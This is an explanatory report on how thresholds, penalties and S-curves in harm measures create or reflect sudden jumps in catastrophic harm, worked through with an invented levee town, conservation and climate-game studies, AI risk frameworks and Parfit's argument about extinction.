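# Thresholds in measures of catastrophic harm: when a sudden jump is justified and when the model creates it

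## What a harm measure is, and three things called a threshold

A harm measure assigns a number to how bad an outcome is compared with a stated baseline. Researchers have built such measures for drug doses, coastal defences and, in recent years, catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. Harm in these models depends on an underlying variable that can change gradually, such as a dose, a temperature, the height of a river or the capability of an AI system. Harm may rise at a roughly steady rate as that variable increases, or it may stay low over a long range and then climb to catastrophic values within a short one. A modeller can produce the second pattern by adding a threshold function, which stays near one value below a given point and near another above it.

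Some analysts think catastrophe is sudden, so a measure of harm should rise suddenly too. Others think the harm grows gradually and the threshold function makes it look sudden.

The two camps often misunderstand each other because "threshold" can mean the level at which a river floods, the cutoff for including an event in a disaster register, or a rule for when people must act.

### Harm and its baseline

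In this example, whose figures are all invented, a town lies behind a levee, an earth embankment that keeps a river out. The top of the levee is at five metres on the river gauge. Water height is the underlying variable, and the simplest harm measure counts deaths from flooding. Even that count needs a baseline. If a flood kills 400 people, the harm is 400 deaths compared with a year without a flood. But if the same water would have killed 600 people without the levee, then compared with that outcome there is no harm to record, and the levee saved 200 lives.

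Philosophers disagree about the right comparison. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, separates comparative accounts, which define harm as being worse off, from non-comparative ones, which define it as being badly off. A comparative account can compare a person's condition with how she was before, or with how she would otherwise have fared. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use the second comparison. They choose a default action and measure harm against what would have followed from it. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, or standard clinical policy for a negligent medical decision.

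A change of baseline can reverse a recommendation, as Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, show with a medical case. They start from utility, a number for how well off a person is, and from a default utility *d* that serves as the baseline. In outline, an outcome with utility *u* involves harm of

max(0, *d* − *u*),

so that harm is the shortfall from the default, and zero if there is no shortfall. A patient can take a medicine that keeps him stable, with utility 0.5, or undergo surgery that will either cure him (utility 1) or kill him (utility 0). Put the chance of death at 10 per cent. If the default is full health, the medicine does harm of 0.5. The surgery has an expected harm of 0.1, expected harm being harm averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Now suppose that the patient has lived with the medicine for years and regards 0.5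 as normal. The medicine then does no harm, the surgery has an expected harm of 0.05, and the advice flips, although neither treatment has changed.

Beckers and his co-authors had earlier defined harm as a yes-or-no matter. They moved to measuring amounts of harm because yes-or-no verdicts don't identify the least harmful of several harmful options. A yes-or-no verdict is already a crude threshold function. It is the same "yes" for a patient whose outcome is slightly below the default and for a patient who dies.

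### Three thresholds on one river

When the river reaches five metres, water runs over the crest and starts to wear the embankment away. Such overtopping is among the most common causes of dam and levee failure, according to *Modeling of Breaching Due to Overtopping Flow and Waves* (2015). The crest is a threshold in the world, a point at which the system itself changes behaviour regardless of who measures it. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) describes a threshold more generally as a value whose crossing generates a transition, in this case from dry streets to flooded ones.

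An agency might keep a register of catastrophes and enter a flood only if it kills more than 1,000 people. That cutoff is a threshold in the measure, a point at which the harm measure starts to count outcomes differently. A flood with 1,000 deaths stays off the register and one with 1,001 goes on it, though no second embankment gave way between the two. Official flood categories draw similar lines. The *100-year Flood* entry in the US National Weather Service's glossary reserves "major flooding" for extensive inundation of structures and roads, and classes lesser consequences as "moderate" or "minor". Beckers and colleagues write such a line into a formula. They add up the harm to individuals, then add a fixed penalty if the average harm to some protected group exceeds the population's average by a set margin. The modeller chooses both the margin and the penalty. If the penalty is large enough,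 any policy that stays within the margin for every protected group ranks above any policy that does not.

Finally, the county orders an evacuation when the gauge reads four metres. It chose that height to give people time to leave, and nothing special happens to the water there. This is a decision threshold, a point at which a rule requires someone to act. A real example is the National Weather Service's *Action Stage*, the river level at which the agency or one of its partners must take mitigating action to prepare for possible flooding. AI developers' capability thresholds, at which a company commits to adding safeguards, are also decision thresholds.

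Each of these can exist without the other two. If the levee stands in an empty valley, where nobody keeps a register or gives orders, water still pours over it at five metres. If there is no levee and the river spreads across a shallow plain, every extra ten centimetres drowns a few more people, and no height is special. The agency still opens its register at the 1,001st death, even if there is no evacuation plan. On the same plain, a county that keeps a running count of deaths but no register can still order everyone out at four metres. For streams without levees, the National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office (WFO) Hydrologic Products* page defines a "monitor stage", at which initial action must begin.

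In practice the thresholds are hard to separate. Suppose the levee fails at five metres and 3,000 people drown at once. A graph of registered catastrophes against water height has a step at five metres, but nobody can tell from the graph alone whether the step comes from the levee or the register. If the town had only 600 inhabitants, the same failure would not appear on the register. Decisions can also affect how a flood is classified. The National Weather Service mentions significant evacuations in its definition of major flooding, and people usually evacuate because someone has told them to.

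Ecologists have drawn the same distinctions under other names. *Structured decision making as a conceptual framework to identify thresholds for conservation* (Martin, Runge and colleagues, 2009) uses the terms ecological, utility and decision thresholds, and treats the utility threshold as a matter of human values. Its worked example is a wetland that supplies farmers with irrigation water and is home to a species of special interest. Below 1,500 units of water the species stops colonising new patches of habitat, which is an ecological threshold, a threshold in the world. The people concerned want at least 30 per cent of suitable patches occupied, so the model gives irrigation its full value if expected occupancy stays above that figure and no value otherwise. This is a utility threshold, a threshold in the measure. An optimisation then finds the decision thresholds, which are the combinations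 of water level and occupancy at which irrigation should begin. When the researchers lowered the ecological threshold to 800 units, the best policy generally allowed irrigation at lower water levels, and when they raised the desired occupancy to 50 per cent, it generally required higher ones.

They also simulated managers who used the 30 per cent goal as their trigger, releasing 550 units of water whenever occupancy was above it and none when it was below. Occupancy fell under 30 per cent more often than with the optimised policy, and the farmers received an average of 409 units a year instead of 504. The wetland is hypothetical and deliberately simple, so the sizes of these losses mean little, but in this example treating two thresholds as one clearly left both parties worse off.

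A decision threshold can also arise in a model that has no other threshold. In the framework of Nichols, Eaton and Martin (2014), in *Thresholds for conservation and management*, ecological and utility thresholds are optional, and solving for the best action produces the decision thresholds. A decision threshold can also move while the physical threshold stays fixed. *Dam Management in the Era of Climate Change* (2025) examines a manager who must balance the risk of overtopping against the cost of low water. The heavier the rainfall, the lower the water level at which the manager should open the spillway fully, even though the dam's height is unchanged.

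### Jumps, kinks and steep rises

A graph of harm can change sharply in three ways. At a jump, the curve breaks, as when the agency's register goes from "no catastrophe" to "catastrophe" with nothing in between. At a kink, the curve is unbroken but its slope changes abruptly. The shortfall formula has a kink at the default, because harm is zero for every outcome above the default and grows point for point below it. A steep but smooth rise has neither a break nor a corner. Zooming in far enough distinguishes the three, because a smooth rise starts to look like a straight line, while the corner at a kink and the gap at a jump remain visible.

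The levee's chance of failure rises smoothly with water height, since an embankment can give way before water reaches its crest. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) models this with a probability that grows exponentially with water height. The chance of failure is 10 per cent at the height for which engineers designed the defence, and 100 per cent at the top of the freeboard, the extra height built above that level. If the invented town's levee has a design height of 4.5 metres and half a metre of freeboard, the formula gives a 1 per cent chance of failure at four metres, 10 per cent at 4.5, about 32 per cent at 4.75 and 100 per cent at five. The death toll on any given night still jumps if the levee fails, but expected harm rises smoothly until the water reaches the crest.

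In this report, a "sharp transition" is any large change in harm over a small change in the underlying variable. It can be a jump from low to catastrophic harm or a steep but continuous rise. A kink may not qualify, because the slope beyond it can be gentle.

Formal work does not always distinguish these shapes. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes an AI system governed by a parameter, such as the computing power spent on training. Loss is zero while the parameter is below a critical value, and above it the system is supposed to jump to a distant and dangerous state. But in the paper's working example, the new state grows from zero as the square root of the distance past the critical value. Perrier offers two loss functions as illustrations. If loss equals the size of the state, the loss curve is vertical where it leaves zero, but it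 has no jump. If loss equals the square of the state, it rises from zero in a straight line, which is a kink. For a true jump, the state must itself jump to a value away from zero, or grow towards infinity near the critical value, a case Perrier also considers.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that several changes may combine to increase harm steeply without any mathematical discontinuity, and illustrates this with a smooth S-shaped score. The paper adds that nothing in the score is calibrated, so it is not evidence that harm from AI would follow such a curve.

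Researchers do not agree on how steep a rise must be to count as a threshold. In the wetland model, the chance that the species dies out in a patch follows a smooth S-curve, and Martin and colleagues marked off its steep part by eye. They concede that some subjectivity is often involved and leave the judgement to each investigator. *Identifying ecological thresholds for regulating human activity*, however, gives the lack of a clear and universally accepted definition as one reason to doubt that regulators can use ecological thresholds at all.

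### Safe zones, cliffs and increments

The shape of the curve matters because people act on it. A model with a threshold suggests that values below the threshold are safe and that harm jumps once it is crossed. In Perrier's model, the loss is zero whether a parameter is at half the critical value or just below it, so the sensible policy is to find the critical value and keep clear of it. Perrier accordingly recommends monitoring such parameters and keeping their range of likely values away from the critical one. A gradual model suggests that every increase matters, even far from any critical value.

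Suppose that a reservoir upstream would lower a flood's peak by 30 centimetres, and that 3,000 people die if the levee fails. If the levee is modelled as a pure cliff at five metres, lowering a peak from 4.5 metres to 4.2 has no benefit because the town was already safe, while lowering one from 5.1 metres to 4.8 saves all 3,000 people. With the smooth failure curve, the first reduction cuts the chance of failure from 10 per cent to about 2.5, saving about 225 expected lives. The second still leaves a failure chance of about 40 per cent, so it saves roughly 1,800. The cliff model therefore understates the benefit of lowering peaks that are already well below the crest, and overstates the benefit of bringing a higher peak down to just below it.

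An official who credits every 30-centimetre reduction with the same benefit would also be wrong, because the reduction near the crest is worth about eight times as much as the other. Some dangers may have no equivalent of the crest. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand over more and more consequential decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, without any single decisive incident.

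## How adding a threshold function makes harm jump

The levee puts a cliff in the graph of deaths because earth gives way at a certain height. A modeller can draw the same cliff without any levee, by adding a term to a formula. Suppose that an underlying variable *x* runs from 0 to 10, and that harm is equal to it:

h(*x*) = *x*.

Every step along the scale adds the same amount of harm, so the scale has no threshold. A modeller can add one at a point *t* in at least four ways, which treat the outcomes on either side of *t* quite differently.

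### Four constructions

The simplest threshold function adds a fixed penalty *K*, so harm is *x* below the threshold and *x* + *K* from the threshold onwards. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, models climate change this way. Each country gains a constant amount from every unit of emissions the world cuts, pays for its own cuts, and suffers a further loss *X* if the world's total cuts fall short of a threshold. The catastrophe is a separate term, so setting *X* to zero removes it and leaves the smooth model that was standard in earlier work on environmental treaties.

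In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg turned a version of this model into a game for groups of ten students. The students could buy poker chips, and each chip bought paid every member of the group five cents. In one treatment, each student also lost €15 unless the group bought at least 150 chips. The 150th chip was therefore worth €15.05 to each student, while the 149th and 151st were worth five cents each.

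A cut-off sets harm below the threshold *t* to zero and leaves harm above it the same as under the plain measure. Perrier's loss function has this form, with zero loss below the critical value. The formula has no *K*. The jump has size *t*, because that is how much harm the modeller has ignored by the time *x* reaches the threshold. If the modeller instead counts only the excess over *t*, as max(0, *x* − *t*), the measure has a kink at *t* but no jump. The shortfall formula of Beckers and colleagues has this shape.

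A threshold function sets harm to zero below the threshold and to *K* at or above it, however far *x* is from the threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites two American laws with such a threshold, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both require AI companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks that materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Legislators wrote that definition to assign duties, not to measure harm. Used as a measure, it would exclude ten separate incidents that cost $900 million each but count a single $1.1 billion incident in full. The paper's own measure for cyberattacks has no threshold. It multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without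 AI. On that measure, ten successful attacks that would not have happened without AI, at $900 million each, come to $9 billion.

Medical statisticians advise against dividing people into groups at a cut-point when analysing research data. According to *Individual participant data meta‐analysis to examine interactions*, researchers can rarely if ever justify treating a person just below a cut-point as completely different from a person just above it. In a study of exercise in pregnancy that the paper cites, splitting women into two groups by body mass index lost as much information as discarding about a third of the data.

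Differences above a threshold sometimes matter little. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, suggest that this may be true of some dangerous capabilities, such as reliably guiding a novice through key steps towards a chemical or biological weapon. Once a model can do that, most of the social harm may already be possible, so further improvement may add little. They also point to quantities with no obvious ceiling, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit. A yes-or-no verdict might be acceptable in the first case, but it would badly misdescribe the second.

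Finally, the modeller can add a smooth S-curve, so that harm becomes

*x* + *K* / (1 + exp(−*s*(*x* − *t*))),

where exp is the exponential function and *s* is the steepness. The added term is close to zero far below the threshold, exactly half of *K* at the threshold, and close to *K* far above it. The curve has no break and no corner.

The table compares the constructions just below and just above a threshold at *t* = 5, with *K* = 100.

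| Harm measure | Harm at *x* = 4.9 | Harm at *x* = 5.1 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, h(*x*) = *x* | 4.9 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Penalty | 4.9 | 105.1 | 100.2 |
| Cut-off | 0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Yes-or-no verdict | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| S-curve, *s* = 1 | 52.4 | 57.6 | 5.2 |
| S-curve, *s* = 10 | 31.8 | 78.2 | 46.4 |

The underlying variable moves by 0.2 in every row. With the penalty, harm rises about 500 times as much as under the plain measure. The penalty is also much larger than the increases in harm that come after it. An outcome at *x* = 10 scores 110, barely more than an outcome half as far along the scale, which scores 105.1.

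The cut-off and the gentle S-curve show almost the same rise, 5.1 and 5.2, although the first is a true jump and the second is a slope that extends over much of the scale. They can be distinguished by taking two measurements closer together. Between *x* = 4.95 and *x* = 5.05, harm still rises by about 5 with the cut-off but by only 2.6 with the S-curve. The levels of harm also differ, since with the gentle curve harm has already reached 52.4 before *x* gets to the supposed threshold.

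### How wide the climb is

The added S-curve never quite starts and never quite finishes, so a modeller who wants to know its width has to choose two points on it. The usual choice is the points at which it has completed 10 per cent and 90 per cent of its rise. If *p* is the completed fraction, then

1 / (1 + exp(−*s*(*x* − *t*))) = *p*,

and solving for *x* gives

*x* = *t* + (1/*s*) ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

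where ln is the natural logarithm. For *p* = 0.9 the logarithm is ln 9, and for *p* = 0.1 it is −ln 9. The distance between the two points is therefore

2 ln 9 / *s* = ln 81 / *s* ≈ 4.39 / *s*.

With *s* = 1, the climb runs from about 2.8 to 7.2, or 44 per cent of the scale, which few people would call a threshold. With *s* = 10, it runs from about 4.78 to 5.22, or 4.4 per cent of the scale, and looks like a cliff on an ordinary graph. The width of the climb doesn't depend on the size of the penalty, so a term worth a million points climbs over the same range as a term worth one.

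Biochemists use the same number to describe how steeply a cell responds to a chemical signal. The response often follows an S-shaped curve called the Hill function. *Ultrasensitive response motifs* measures the curve's steepness by comparing the signal needed for 90 per cent of the maximum response with the signal needed for 10 per cent. On the least steep of the standard curves, the signal must increase 81-fold to raise the response from 10 to 90 per cent. *Phosphate Sink Containing Two-Component Signaling Systems as Tunable Threshold Devices* calculates the steepness as ln 81 divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two signals, so at a steepness of 4, a threefold increase produces the same rise. The formula matches the width above because a Hill curve is the same S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the signal. Plotting it on an ordinary axis changes how abrupt it looks.

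The width describes the whole climb, but the slope changes from point to point. When the curve has completed a fraction *p* of its rise, its slope is *K* × *s* × *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is greatest halfway up, where it equals *Ks*/4, or 25 points of harm per unit of *x* for the gentle curve and 250 for the steep one. The plain harm underneath adds 1 to each slope. Because the slope depends on the product of *K* and *s*, measuring it near the threshold doesn't determine either one. For example, a penalty of 10 with a steepness of 10 has the same maximum slope as a penalty of 100 with a steepness of 1, but it adds a tenth of the harm over a tenth of the distance.

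Measured by percentage growth, the most dramatic part of the gentle curve is far below the threshold. Between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, the curve's added term grows by more than 160 per cent, from 1.8 to 4.7, but this adds only three points of harm. Between *x* = 5 and *x* = 6, it grows by 46 per cent and adds 23 points. This is one reason biochemists keep the local and overall measures separate, and *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* derives a relationship between them.

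A threshold's location and steepness can depend on the model's other inputs, rather than being chosen directly by the modeller. In the score that Sienicki and Sienicki use to illustrate AI risk, the input to the S-curve is a weighted sum of several risk factors and products of pairs of factors. Suppose, with invented weights, that the sum is −10 + *z* + *wz*, where *z* is an AI system's capability on a scale from 0 to 10 and *w* is the weakness of the safeguards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the safeguards are perfect (*w* = 0), the sum is *z* − 10, so the threshold location is 10 and the steepness is 1. If they are as weak as possible (*w* = 1), the sum is 2*z* − 10, so the location falls to 5 and the steepness doubles, even though the formula is the same.

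Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that an S-curve of this kind is above zero for every finite input. The gentle curve in the table adds 0.7 points of harm even at *x* = 0. If a harm is impossible under some conditions, the modeller has to specify that separately.

### One slope with two sources

Harm usually comes at the end of a chain. More computing power may raise an AI system's capability, and greater capability may raise harm. If the underlying variable *x* depends on a driver *c*, the chain rule of calculus gives

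slope of harm in *c* = (slope of harm in *x*) × (slope of *x* in *c*).

The same identity holds for differences, so it also applies to jumps, which have no slope. The rise in harm per unit of *c* equals the rise in harm per unit of *x* times the rise in *x* per unit of *c*. The harm measure determines the first factor, and the world determines the second. Either factor can produce a sharp transition by itself.

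This division works only if *x* is the last quantity in the chain before evaluation begins. In the river example, water height would be a poor choice for *x* because the levee stands between the height and the deaths. If height is the driver and deaths are *x*, the levee's failure appears in the slope of deaths against height, and the register's cutoff appears separately in the slope of the measure against deaths.

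If the driver *c* runs from 0 to 100 and *x* = *c*/10, the slope of *x* is 0.1 everywhere, so the world being modelled has no sharp change. With the steep S-curve in the measure, harm rises by 25.1 points per unit of the driver at *c* = 50 and by 0.1 at *c* = 30. All of this 251-fold difference comes from the function the modeller added. Setting *K* to zero makes harm a straight line again.

Suppose instead that *x* follows an S-curve from near 0 to near 10, with a steepness of 0.5 and a midpoint at *c* = 50. Its slope at the midpoint is 1.25, which is 12.5 times that of the straight line. With the plain measure, harm also rises at 1.25 points per unit of the driver, and all of the steepness comes from the world. If the modeller then adds the gentle S-curve to the measure, the slope at the midpoint becomes 32.5. This is 325 times the slope for the straight line with the plain measure, with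 a factor of 12.5 coming from the world and 26 from the measure. An analyst who had only the graph of harm against the driver would see a single steep climb and could not tell how much of it came from each.

In Anterola and colleagues' cyber model, harm can rise sharply even though the measure has no threshold function. An attack succeeds only if all its required phases succeed, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each phase. One of the tests they draw on is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. If every step had a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent at 95 per cent per step and 72 per cent at 99 per cent. Raising each step's chance of success from 90 to 99 per cent would therefore increase expected harm about 21-fold. This steep rise depends on the assumption that every step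 is necessary. Where an attacker can get in either by phishing or through a software flaw, the model uses a different formula, in which success by one route is enough.

Harm can also spread from one person to another. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) measures the proportion of an institution's members who are engaging in harm, with no penalty or cut-off. Each member joins in once the pressure from those already doing harm exceeds their personal threshold. If enough members are close to their thresholds, a small disturbance grows until the institution settles at a positive rate of harm; otherwise it dies away.

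A measure can also smooth out a sharp change in the world. In Perrier's working example, the state grows as the square root of the distance past the critical value, so a loss that grows as the fourth power of the state grows only as the square of that distance. The loss therefore starts rising from zero with zero slope, even though the state starts rising with infinite slope. Someone who looked only at the loss would see no corner at the critical value.

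Fogelson and colleagues define a performance metric as the whole curve relating the computing power used in training to the measured result, so the metric combines both sources of a jump. They warn that the choice of metric may make two groups of AI models seem to converge or diverge.

### What size, location and steepness control

The size *K* sets the total harm the threshold adds. The location *t* sets where on the scale it adds that harm, and the steepness *s* sets how much of the scale the increase is spread over. A choice between two invented plans shows how differently the three affect a decision. The steady plan leaves *x* at 4.5 for certain. The risky plan has a 90 per cent chance of leaving it at 2 and a 10 per cent chance of leaving it at 6. The table gives the expected harm of each plan.

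| Harm measure | Steady plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.5 | 2.4 |
| Penalty of 100 at *t* = 5 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| Penalty of 1,000 at *t* = 5 | 4.5 | 102.4 |
| Penalty of 100 at *t* = 4 | 104.5 | 12.4 |
| S-curve of 100 at *t* = 5, *s* = 10 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
| S-curve of 100 at *t* = 5, *s* = 1 | 42.3 | 14.0 |

The risky plan is better on the plain measure. Adding a penalty at a threshold of 5 makes the steady plan better once the penalty exceeds 21 points, and increasing it further doesn't change the choice. People who disagree about whether the penalty for a catastrophe should be 100 points or 1,000 can therefore agree on the steady plan. They will still disagree about how much to give up for it, since its advantage is about 8 points with the smaller penalty and 98 with the larger.

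The result is more sensitive to the threshold's location. The steady plan wins only if the penalty begins above 4.5 and no higher than 6. A threshold at 4 penalises the steady plan, and a threshold at 7 penalises neither plan, so the risky one wins in both cases. Cancer researchers face a similar problem when they group patients by the level of a tumour marker. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* notes that results can vary with the cut-point, and that a split at the median or another percentile fixed in advance does not introduce bias.

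The steepness of the added curve, *s*, determines whether an outcome just below the threshold counts as safe. With *s* = 10, the curve adds less than one point to the steady plan's outcome of 4.5. With *s* = 1, it adds 38, and the risky plan comes out better even though the curve's size and location haven't changed. The claim that values just below a threshold are harmless therefore depends on the curve being steep.

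A threshold's location also means little until the modeller says which variable it is on. Anterola and colleagues compare two company thresholds for cyber risk. OpenAI's "High" level, in its framework of April 2025, depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold, from September 2025, depends on whether the model adds expected harm on a severe scale. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's. Harm can depend on access to the model as well as on its capability. Anterola and colleagues multiply harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model the public can use through an online interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. If harm were capability times this factor, a harm threshold of 5 would be reached at a capability of 10 with a factor of 0.5, and at a capability of 2.5 with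 a factor of 2.

Barrett's treaty model is just as sensitive to the threshold's location. If countries know where the climate threshold is, and avoiding catastrophe is worth far more than it costs, a treaty can easily coordinate them to stay on the safe side. This result holds when the size of the catastrophe is uncertain, but normally fails when the threshold's location is uncertain. An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty (2012)*, also found that cooperation survived uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe.

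In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, groups bought an average of 49 chips when there was no threshold, 151 when they knew the threshold was at 150, and 77 when it could be anywhere from 100 to 200. The penalty was €15 in both threshold treatments, and the average location was the same. Averaging over the possible locations turns the step into a ramp, where each chip between 100 and 200 lowers the expected penalty by 15 cents, but the more expensive chips that a group needed to get past 100 cost €1 each.

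*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes another of Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, with narrower ranges. No group avoided catastrophe when the range was 20 chips wide or more, but four in ten did when it ran from 145 to 155, a range that makes the ramp worth €1.50 a chip. Hurlstone and colleagues also ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, some of whom received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Cooperation improved if the warning brought the uncertainty to within 10 per cent of the threshold's value, though not reliably enough to prevent catastrophe. A warning that brought it only to within 30 per cent did not improve cooperation.

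## The case from value: some losses differ in kind

A modeller who adds a penalty of 100 points at a threshold needs a reason to think that outcomes there are 100 points worse. Some philosophers would give a moral reason. On their view, killing everyone on Earth is a different kind of loss from killing a great many people, and a measure that only counts deaths misses the difference. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

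1. Some outcomes, such as extinction, an irreversible loss or a fall below what life requires, are worse than the outcomes just short of them by far more than the extra quantity lost.
2. A harm measure should reflect how bad outcomes are.
3. Therefore, a harm measure should contain a threshold.

The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, even if both premises are true. A measure that counts the right quantity can register a sudden loss without a threshold function. For example, a plain count of deaths rises sharply when a levee fails.

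### Peace, 99 per cent and everyone

Parfit (1984) gives the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons*. He compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and Parfit asks which of the two differences is greater. He believes that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", though he says most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the 99 per cent war.

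Most people are right if harm is measured by the number of deaths. With a population of eight billion, the war that kills 99 per cent of people causes 7.92 billion deaths and leaves 80 million survivors. Killing everyone would add only 80 million deaths.

Parfit's reason is that extinction could destroy nearly all of human history, since the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. He expects two very different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness lost. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas would come in future centuries.

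If eight billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, and each lived for a century, about 80 quadrillion people would live in total, ten million times the present population. *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* (Rendall 2012) quotes a lower estimate, on which extinction would be roughly a million times worse than the 99 per cent war, measured by the number of people who would never live.

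A utilitarian can accept all this without a threshold function. She adds up present and future happiness and counts a loss twice as large as twice as bad. Harm jumps between 99 and 100 per cent because the last deaths also prevent all future lives. The jump is relative to deaths, the driver, while harm stays proportional to lost happiness, the underlying variable. A modeller who counts only deaths might still add a penalty for extinction to represent the future lives that the count leaves out. The penalty should then equal the value of that future.

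People also dispute whether extinction would be so bad. According to *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023), the claim that it would be follows quite naturally if the goodness of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare over all time. The claim is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. On the simplest such view, people who are never born lose nothing, so the last 80 million deaths count no more than any other 80 million. Others give much more weight to reducing suffering than to increasing happiness, or think that human extinction would be a net benefit because of what humans do to other species. The same war can therefore have an enormous jump in harm at the end or none, depending on the view of value.

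### Irreversible losses and the chance of recovery

Parfit's ranking also depends on the survivors of the 99 per cent war being able to rebuild. Permanence is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which *Extinction of the human species* adopts. The definition covers both extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. But nobody can observe when a catastrophe happens whether the loss is permanent. People can only estimate the probability that it will be, and that probability can rise gradually.

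Suppose that after a war humanity either recovers fully or loses its entire future. Expected harm, counted in lives, is then

*D* + *qF*,

where *D* is the number of people killed, *F* is the number who would otherwise have lived in the future, and *q* is the chance that humanity never recovers. If *q* is zero until the last person dies, harm jumps by *F* at that moment. It seems more likely that *q* rises as the number of survivors falls. As an invented example, let *q* be 100,000 divided by the sum of 100,000 and the number of survivors.

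| Share killed | Survivors | Chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 0.12% |
| 99.9% | 8 million | 1.2% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 11% |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | 56% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 93% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Expected harm now has no jump, because nearly all of the expected future is lost before the last person dies. With a future of 80 quadrillion lives, even the war that kills 99 per cent of people causes an expected loss of about 100 trillion future lives, more than 12,000 times the number it kills.

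The objection removes the break in the curve but leaves much of its steepness. The chance of no recovery climbs from 10 to 90 per cent as the number of survivors falls from 900,000 to about 11,000, a difference of only about 0.01 per cent of the original population. A graph of expected harm against the share killed would still rise almost vertically near 100 per cent. Someone who thinks that extinction calls for a sharp transition can therefore accept the point about recovery and keep most of their conclusion.

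Different assumptions about recovery can reverse Parfit's ranking. If present deaths are negligible compared with the future, his ranking holds only if the chance of no recovery after the 99 per cent war is below one half. Replacing the 100,000 in the formula with a billion, on the theory that an industrial civilisation needs a very large population, raises the chance of no recovery to 93 per cent. Most of the expected loss then comes between peace and the 99 per cent war.

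Recovery may also be partial. *Population After a Catastrophe* argues that futures in which humanity overcomes its limits on reproduction and expands to the stars appear significantly less likely after a catastrophe, and that a world that did recover would probably have values very different from ours. Partial recoveries would fill the range between full recovery and total loss. *q* itself could still jump if an economy collapses below some minimum population, but the model would not have created that threshold.

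Irreversible losses short of extinction raise the same problem. Greaves considers a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, apparently for good. One definition she examines counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She measures that value by what immediate, painless extinction would destroy. She suggests 90 per cent as the large fraction, but says 50 per cent would also be reasonable. If the regime had a 30 per cent chance of being overthrown and would otherwise destroy everything of value, the takeover would destroy 70 per cent of expected value. It would then be an existential catastrophe with a cut-off of 50 per cent but not with one of 90. Greaves calls the cut-off "somewhat vague or arbitrary" and thinks it should be, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

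In another of Greaves's cases, artificial intelligence has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the inner circle knows. Everyone else reasonably hopes for its overthrow. Suppose they put the chance that it is permanent at 20 per cent, and then they learn the truth. A measure based on their beliefs would jump from 20 per cent of the future lost to 100 per cent, although the regime was just as secure the day before. Greaves prefers to say that the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery is only evidence of it. Her solution is to count what an event would cause if it happened and ignore what news of it would indicate.

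### No single death makes a catastrophe

Hardly anyone believes that the millionth death in a famine is much worse than the one before it, but a harm measure that adds a penalty at the millionth death would imply that it is.

Parfit makes a similar objection in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, although his subject is personal identity. He imagines a range of operations that replace more and more of his cells and change his psychology, until the person who wakes up resembles Greta Garbo and has no connection with him. Robert Nozick held that one can care equally about any future person who is closely enough related to oneself. Parfit replies that this requires a sharp line somewhere in the range. The people on either side of the line would differ by only a few cells and perhaps a new desire to be alone, which seems too little to justify a sudden drop in concern. He says such a drop would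 be rational only if some further fact held completely up to that point and then stopped holding.

The argument and its exception both apply to deaths only by analogy. A sudden jump in harm is reasonable if something other than the number of deaths changes at that point. Extinction is the best candidate, since the last death leaves nobody alive. Nothing comparable happens at the thousandth death in a flood or the millionth in a famine. But even with extinction, most of the loss may come before the last death, because a few scattered survivors may have no realistic chance of rebuilding.

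Parfit eventually withdrew part of his objection. Nozick had defended caring about one's identity as if it were all-or-nothing, and Parfit accepted that this attitude might be rational in practice even though it doesn't match reality. By the same reasoning, an official could find a line at a million deaths useful without believing that harm changes there.

Vagueness is a weaker objection to a steep curve than to a step. If an S-curve completes the middle 80 per cent of its rise over 100,000 deaths, no single death adds more than about one part in 91,000 of the penalty. The modeller still has to choose the centre and width of the rise, and common usage doesn't determine either. *Extinction of the human species* notes that even the established term "global catastrophic risk" lacks a crisp definition.

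### Falling below what life requires

Some goods are worth little unless a person has enough of them. Rendall points out that food or medicine loses much of its value if it is shared evenly and nobody then gets enough to live.

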